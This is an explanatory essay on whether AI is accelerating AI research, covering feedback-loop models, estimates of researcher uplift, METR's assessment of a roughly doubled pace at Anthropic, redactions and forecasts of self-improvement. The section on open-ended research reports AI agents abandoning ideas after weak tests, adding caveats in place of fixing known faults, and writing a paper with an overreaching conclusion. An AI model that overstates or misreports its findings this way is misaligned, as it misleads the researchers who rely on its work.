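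Inventions did become more common, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. The most successful, a training method called Muon, was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This shows that a cheap experiment can lead to an improvement that works at scale. But METR warns that tricks that help only small models probably won't carry over to larger ones. The records don't show how many attempts failed, so nobody can work out how many experiments each success took.

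Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rates these contributions as shallow to moderate. But they look much like recent human ones, though four are too few for a comparison. One system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed.

### How much cheaper experiments would have to get

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a year and its compute for experiments grows fourfold a year. After three years, it has 64 times as much. If the compute needed per experiment also grows fourfold a year, in step with the largest models, the laboratory still runs 100 experiments a year. If it grows as fast as in Barnett's data, the laboratory runs about 400 a year. If it stays constant, the laboratory runs 6,400 a year.

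Past evidence doesn't settle which of these is closest to the truth. Josephson accepts Davidson's argument that laboratories can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. The choice among them also affects estimates of how well labour can replace compute, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers for raw compute and near-frontier experiments.

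With a fixed stock of chips, the number of experiments can grow only if each one gets cheaper. Take the earlier example in which AI does all the research, r is 1.5, λ is 0.5 and experiments have a weight e of two-thirds. Let each doubling of software efficiency divide the cost of a useful experiment by 2^s. The laboratory can then run 2^s times as many, and the strength of the feedback loop is

r × (1 − e + e × s)

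If test models have to keep up with the best models, the laboratory uses all of its efficiency gains to make the test models better. Each experiment then needs as much compute as before, so s is 0 and the loop has a strength of 0.5. If a test model of fixed ability is good enough, each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, so s is 1 and the strength is 1.5.

| Cost of a useful experiment after each software doubling | Strength of the loop | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
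|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 107 months |
| 29% lower | 1.0 | 60 months |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 38 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would take only 55 months, as in the version of the twelve-month example where experiments kept shrinking. The calculation holds r fixed, although counting past experiments instead of chips would also change the estimate of r. Like the earlier example, it uses the Cobb–Douglas function, which favours acceleration.

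In the middle row, a useful experiment would need only 3% of its original compute after ten doublings. The test model would still be better than the first one, with 32 times its effective compute, but the effective compute of the laboratory's largest models would have grown about 1,000-fold. The gap between the test model and the largest models would have widened 32-fold, and researchers would have to extrapolate further each year. Researchers have coped with a widening gap before, since the experiments in Barnett's data also fell further behind the largest models. But those experiments still used more compute every year, and nobody has yet shown that research can keep its pace when experiments use less.

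## Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster research

The models require an estimate of how much AI adds to research labour, and most of the figures so far have been guesses about a future workforce. Data on today's AI tools mostly cover single tasks or quantities of code. Estimating the pace of AI progress from these data takes two more steps. The first is to estimate *researcher uplift*, which is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI help. The second is to estimate the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI progress becomes. The multiplier is usually smaller than the uplift because progress also depends on chips and experiments.

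Suppose AI makes a researcher ten times faster at coding, which used to take half her time. By Amdahl's law, she gets through her old workload 1.8 times as fast. If every researcher speeds up this much, the stock of chips stays fixed, and labour and chips have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas production function, research goes only 1.35 times as fast.

### Timed tasks and self-reports

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because many later estimates rely on self-reports.

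METR ran another trial in late 2025, but developers had become much less willing to work without AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, writes that this made it impossible to measure the gain from AI with a randomised trial. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, a trial includes only the remaining tasks and underestimates the gain.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and doctoral students, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

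The two measures differ because people use AI to take on tasks they would otherwise not do. In METR's example, an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other 90%, the speed measure comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. But the academic would never have built the website by hand, and it may add very little to the research.

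The answers about value may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

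### From written code to finished software

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of self-reporting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for checking before they are added to the main program. Its active developers went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

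AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x by April 2026. The gain began with a jump of about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

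The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company relied more on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but He and colleagues had no measure of how much the added code accomplished.

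The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022, but in older projects it was only 12% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This may help explain METR's early result, since its developers worked on mature projects. If research code is mostly new, a laboratory might see a larger gain than this company's average.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains from AI tools through to released software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools include autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete whole tasks on their own.

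| Output compared with before adoption | Autocomplete | With interactive agents too | With autonomous agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3x | 10.7x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 3.4x | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4x | 2.4x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.8x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.3x | not measured |

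Some of the fall from 17.3x to 1.3x comes from AI writing more lines of code than a person would for the same purpose, but the gain also shrinks between commits and releases, which don't depend on the number of lines. The 1.3x leaves out any contribution from autonomous agents, since they can't release software themselves. Part of the gains may also have a cause other than AI, such as developers adopting new tools just before a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

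Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with the CES formula. At each stage, a person combines the previous stage's output with their own effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of three-quarters on the previous stage's output. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20% because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. A tool that takes over the stage where work piles up can therefore increase releases more than one that only writes more code.

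The big app stores got more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes the researchers as saying that developers still have to test and polish their products and adapt them to what users want.

The losses could be smaller in an AI laboratory than in a software business, because code for an experiment doesn't have to attract users and much of it only has to work once. But they could also be larger, because the last stages of research need chips as well as people. The nearest comparison inside a laboratory is the OpenAI figure that Naam cited, in which experiments per researcher rose far less than token use.

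### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from a similar figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed at first that the new code was as good as the old and that AI helped only with coding.

His simplest model combines code and all other work in a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the weight on code is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share is β and code output rises M-fold, then

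researcher uplift = M^β

With β at 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8x. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give 1.9x, and 0.7 would give 4.3x.

The Cobb–Douglas function fixes the share of time spent coding, but researchers might respond to AI by coding more or less. Kwa therefore also used the CES formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Code output is the speed of coding multiplied by the time spent on it, and the combination of speed and time that produces the same eightfold rise depends on σ.

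| σ | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.1x |

If code and other work are complements, researchers move the time they save into other work. Producing eight times the code in fewer hours then requires an enormous speed-up per hour, but the extra code is worth less. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same output. The differences in speed-up and in the value of the extra code almost cancel, so the uplift stays close to 2.8x in both cases. This is partly luck, because the eightfold increase in code is near the increase at which they cancel best, about 7.4-fold.

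The table also helps narrow the range for σ. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, or that they code more than 23 times as fast, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 is below that limit. The two results concern different kinds of work, and Kwa's limit also assumes that researchers divide their time well and write only code worth writing. If σ for research were 0.25, an eightfold rise in code would more likely mean that much of the code is padding.

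In a third model, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick script, more than high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. The speed-up for high-stakes code is set to the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is 2.3x to 2.7x.

The weakest part of the argument is that it treats all lines of code as equal. In METR's early trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI as without it, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by 1.8 leaves 4.4x, and the third model then gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa replies that Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at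 the start of that period, so more verbose code can't explain much of the later rise.

He also accepts that people use AI to write things they hardly need. His examples from METR include building a web page to follow long-running agents and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Researchers may write code because AI has made it more fun, and some of Anthropic's code presumably goes into products rather than research. If AI needed 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, and half of the remaining code were worthless, useful output would have risen only 2.7-fold. The simplest model would then give an uplift of 1.6x.

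AI now helps with more than coding, which is also a reason for a higher estimate. If it made all other work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree. The eightfold rise supports some uplift, but we can't tell whether it is 1.6x or 3x without data on what the code was for.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

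Even a well-measured productivity gain can mean several things. Anthropic published a survey in which staff reported that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company hadn't made clear what "four times as productive" meant.

He defines a fourfold *serial labour acceleration* as help worth as much as having every employee, without AI, work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold *parallel labour acceleration* is worth as much as having four times as many employees of the same kind. The parallel version is much less useful because some work must be done in sequence and employees need to coordinate. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, four times as many coders are worth only a doubling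 of speed.

A third question staff might have answered is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That figure rises when people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, like the academic's website. The share of work that AI does is another separate measure. According to Greenblatt, AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration, because people may spend much of their time working out what to ask for.

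Survey respondents may not distinguish these meanings. METR also asked its respondents how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. These answers should have been higher than the answers to the question about months, because extra people get in each other's way, but METR found no clear difference.

Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was a serial acceleration of only about 1.55x. To convert such figures into progress, he uses

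pace of AI R&D = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.45 on compute. If labour goes four times as fast and compute stays the same, R&D goes about 2.1 times as fast. He then assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which AI help doesn't speed up. Overall progress therefore goes roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3).

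Kwa's guess that a 3.5x uplift would double the pace of R&D uses the same formula. Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take a 5.3x uplift. The table applies both steps to the estimates above.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Pace of R&D | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Eightfold code, a third of it useful | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
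| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Eightfold code at face value | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Enough to double R&D | 3.5x | 2x | 1.7x |
| Enough to double overall progress | 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |

The weight on compute matters more than the differences between most of these rows. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take a serial acceleration of 3.7x at a weight of 0.3 and 21x at 0.7. Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, based on spending, is near the top of this range. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would require an uplift about ten times what it observed, or around 40x. If the 4x in its survey meant serial acceleration, that claim would imply a weight on compute of about three-quarters. Greenblatt doubts the claim and suspects that the survey mostly captured a general impression.

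By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Under Greenblatt's formula, a serial acceleration of that size would make overall progress about three times as fast. His own guess for April gives only 1.2x, which is within the range he had expected for 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that range as 1.15x to 1.3x. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace lies between 1.2x and 3x, so adding up individual gains could have made a forecast much too high or much too low.

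### Research that no test can score

All these estimates treat labour as a single quantity, but AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and people who had spent months on the same questions graded the agents' work.

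Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and a separate budget for chips. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors rated the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up all its ideas within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

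More money wouldn't have helped much, because both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this time the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money on trying out ideas and had little left for testing the best one properly.

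These are failures of research taste, which in the models is the main way to make progress with a fixed stock of chips. An agent that rejects a good idea after a bad test saves some computing but loses the idea. If such failures are typical, today's agents help much more with engineering than with choosing experiments.

Two projects are too few to establish that. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited. The agents also worked almost entirely alone, while researchers at a laboratory can choose the direction themselves and leave the engineering to AI. AI can therefore make researchers much more productive even if agents can't yet run a project.

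Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at frontier companies is open-ended in this way. Much of it may be improving a score that a computer can check, and agents are much better at that. They cite a report from the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speed run.

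## The speed of progress measured across a whole laboratory

Estimates based on individual researchers depend on a series of guesses about what their extra work is worth. Measuring how fast a laboratory's models improve is more direct. If researchers used AI mainly to write code they didn't need, or if experiments held up everything else, the models would improve no faster than before.

Outsiders could previously measure a laboratory's progress only from its released models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to its internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending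 on AI agents, and records of who had contributed to which advances. They also conducted about 15 interviews. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Most but not all of the team agreed. The result was not what METR would have expected, because progress depends on growing compute and has diminishing returns, so a large acceleration probably requires some other input to grow remarkably fast.

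### From test scores to a rate

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The slope of its models' scores over time gives the rate of improvement. A model that Anthropic never released is best dated by the day it became available to most employees. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

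The unreleased models make a big difference to this result. In the spring, Anthropic calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months ahead. But Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out later, was only one point above it, or less than a month ahead. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

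METR could also use three newer models that Anthropic had kept internal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The three models' scores make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The index also has no natural unit. To put easy and hard tests on one scale, its designers have to assume how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. A different assumption can stretch or shrink the top of the scale, where all the recent models are, and so change how fast they seem to be improving. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about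 equally well.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

The overall judgement also uses evidence that METR wasn't free to publish, so it doesn't depend only on the index.

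The earlier rate may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate of progress was a third higher than the one METR used for comparison, 1.9x becomes about 1.4x. The index also consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so Salvaggio's objection that such gains may not carry over to other abilities applies here too. Some of its benchmarks are also close to saturation. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and that AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were becoming.

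### Why Epoch's public trend looks steadier

The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose at a steady rate of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

Unreleased models explain only part of the difference. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only to someone who counts them. But if a company always released its models four months after finishing them, the public trend would lag four months behind the internal one and have the same slope. An acceleration that began in October 2025 should then have reached the public index by the spring. If it did not appear there until September, either most of it must have come in the last few months or the delay before release must have grown.

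Epoch's index also tracks the best model from any company, whereas AECI in the main analysis tracks only Anthropic's. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year, and a company that starts seven points behind catches up in a year. Its score rises by 21 points, one and a half times as much as the industry's best. After that, the company has to advance the frontier itself to keep improving at that rate.

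METR's figure of 1.4x with all developers included may reflect something like this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading.

An industry's revenue growth can speed up even if each company in it keeps growing at the same rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

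The public index is evidence against a doubling across the whole industry before autumn 2026, but it doesn't contradict a doubling at Anthropic. Nobody has yet made a similar assessment of another laboratory.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute has grown for years. Steady growth in compute would produce a steady rise in scores, so compute could explain a steeper rise only if its growth had sped up. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of the company's work and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the steeper rise.

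This conclusion may not apply to experiment compute, which is a separate input. Anthropic's stock-market filing showed research, training and internal use taking a growing share of a fast-growing compute budget. If experiment compute grew faster than before, it could have contributed to the acceleration without any help from AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. Its detailed reasons are redacted, but some of the interviews are public. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now test many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

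If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 4x. The uplift would be about 1.7x at the low end of METR's range for the overall pace and about 9x at the high end. Kwa's July estimate of 2.5x from coding agents is between those two figures.

The staff's estimates are much higher. The twelvefold average for October comes from informal Slack polls, in which employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much more productive the most capable internal model made them. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. If both answers are taken literally, overall progress under Greenblatt's formula rose from 2.1 to almost three times the rate without AI in those few months. METR gives the polls very little weight, because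 people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's work isn't the same as a gain in the company's progress. However, it considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

People still direct the research. Interviewees told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting researchers, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. For now, the doubling is evidence about what human researchers can do with a great deal of help from AI. It doesn't test whether AI's own research taste can drive progress, as most of the fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Model require.

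### Whether experiments are holding Anthropic back

The researcher who used to skip experiments was describing a laboratory where labour limited the number of experiments. If the chips had already been in constant use, saving a day on coding would not have let anyone run more experiments, though it might have helped them choose better ones.

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

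Progress could continue at the present rate for 12 months even if experiments kept it from accelerating. METR does say there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration, because it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, but it adds that it may be missing important bottlenecks. Its list includes the chips that experiments need but not the time they take to run, which could still be a constraint after a chip shortage ended.

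The dates of the unreleased models suggest that training time isn't yet a tight limit. Anthropic finished three training runs in about four months, though Chan and colleagues estimate that a single run can take three months or more. The runs may have overlapped, or the newer models may have started from earlier ones instead of from scratch. Either approach would let a laboratory produce models more often without shortening its longest runs.

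The doubling also helps rule out the lowest ceilings on research speed. If a third of overall progress comes from larger training runs, and those grew only as fast as before, software progress must have become 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. This couldn't have happened in a laboratory with a fixed ceiling of 2x, where only half of the work can speed up. But it fits a ceiling of about 6x, the value that follows from the manufacturing figure. If the true acceleration was only 1.3x, software progress needed to be just 1.45 times as fast, which is possible even with a ceiling of 2x.

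### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks.

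Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

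His reason for withholding the details is plausible, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor. But without those details, it is almost impossible for outsiders to assess the finding about experiment compute. The public can see at least part of the benchmark trend, but not the details of the bottlenecks, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

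Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

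### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic had published several estimates of its own before November. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called an overall factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calculated from figures in the private version that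 one leading indicator implied 1.97x. "Roughly two" would have been a more informative description of that figure than "less than two".

Anthropic published the later estimates in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it releases with its models. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, in September, gave at least 1.5x, and the Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR's 1.9x is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models.

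A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it to define "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

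Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She thinks, from reading the public version, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its review of the models Anthropic had in July. It agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

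Whether Anthropic has met the first condition depends on the rate used for comparison. The policy specifies the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI made much difference. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and it warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace before March 2024, doubling its pace from the comparison period might not be enough. But the comparison rate may also be too high, because AI was already helping with research in 2025.

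### What it takes to keep up a doubled pace

Cotra calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Like Greenblatt, she accounts for the contributions of larger training runs and experiment compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, software progress must be two to three times as fast, and researchers' labour must be worth four to nine times as much as before. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the gain needed rises to around 10x after several months at the new pace.

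She notes that this is close to the staff's answer of 12x. The agreement isn't strong support, because her figure could easily be half or twice as large and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If labour is harder to substitute for compute than she assumes, the same doubling takes more labour. With the manufacturing figure and equal weights, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 11 times as much labour, compared with about six times under Cobb–Douglas. A second elevenfold increase in labour would make progress only four times as fast as it was originally.

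Cotra's point about easy ideas also shows what it takes to sustain a higher pace. Suppose software used to double twice a year and now doubles four times, and r is 1.5. The two extra doublings need 1.33 extra doublings of research input. If labour, which has half the weight, has to supply all of this, it must double an extra 2.67 times, which means growing more than sixfold on top of its usual growth. If doubling labour and chips together doubles the pace, a labour uplift of 4x is enough to reach the new pace at the start of the year, but the uplift must rise to about 25x by the end of the year to maintain that pace. If the uplift stays at 4x, the pace drops to about 1.25 times the old one within the year.

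A year of doubled progress is therefore some evidence that AI's help grew during that year, unless the year began with a much larger jump. The staff polls are further evidence of growth, since the average answer rose from about four to twelve between April and October. Cotra expects the help to keep growing, because better models will speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

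Other forecasters extended different trends and reached similar dates. Todd, in a comment that thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but grants that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. These forecasts assume that recent growth in AI's contribution will continue, which is the point in dispute.

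That growth came from both more chips and better software. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and part of that spending pays for the agents that help its researchers. A software intelligence explosion would have to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, but Anthropic's stock grew fast throughout the period METR measured.

A lasting doubling doesn't require runaway growth either. In the earlier model with a growing supply of chips, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.6 makes software progress 2.5 times as fast and keeps it at that pace. This is enough to double the pace of overall progress if a third of it comes from larger training runs. A strength of 0.6 is the top of the range implied by Ho and Whitfill's estimates when they include experiment compute. A loop with a strength above 1 would also reach the doubled pace, but progress would then keep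 accelerating.

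## Which data would tell the models apart

The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show which kind of feedback loop is operating. Older data don't either, because the inputs on which the models differ have rarely changed separately.

### Why past data can't settle it

Very different versions of the growth equation fit Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff, compute spending and training efficiency equally well.

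| Weight on experiment compute | r that fits the data | Strength of the loop once chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Two-thirds | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

In the top row, full automation leads to runaway growth. In the bottom row, extra researchers make no difference at all.

Data from companies whose staff grew much faster than their stock of chips, or the reverse, would help separate these cases. But there are few frontier laboratories, and Whitfill and Wu had data from only four. Companies also choose how much to spend. If a company hires people and buys chips because its research is going well, progress is causing the spending as well as resulting from it.

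Researchers don't agree on how to measure progress either. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency: 3x for the first main stage of training, and 3.5x and 10x for the whole process of building a model. A tenfold gain is about twice as many doublings as a threefold gain, so using the highest estimate instead of the lowest would roughly double r. Efficiency can also improve without the best models getting better. Chan and colleagues give the example of a test where the cost of scoring 50% falls every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. METR has instead looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

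Automation is also taking research far outside the range of past data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing software growth by research input growth gives r only while software improves at a steady rate, so this estimate becomes unreliable if automation changes that rate. But the next few years could be more informative than the past ten, because AI labour may now grow much faster than the supply of chips.

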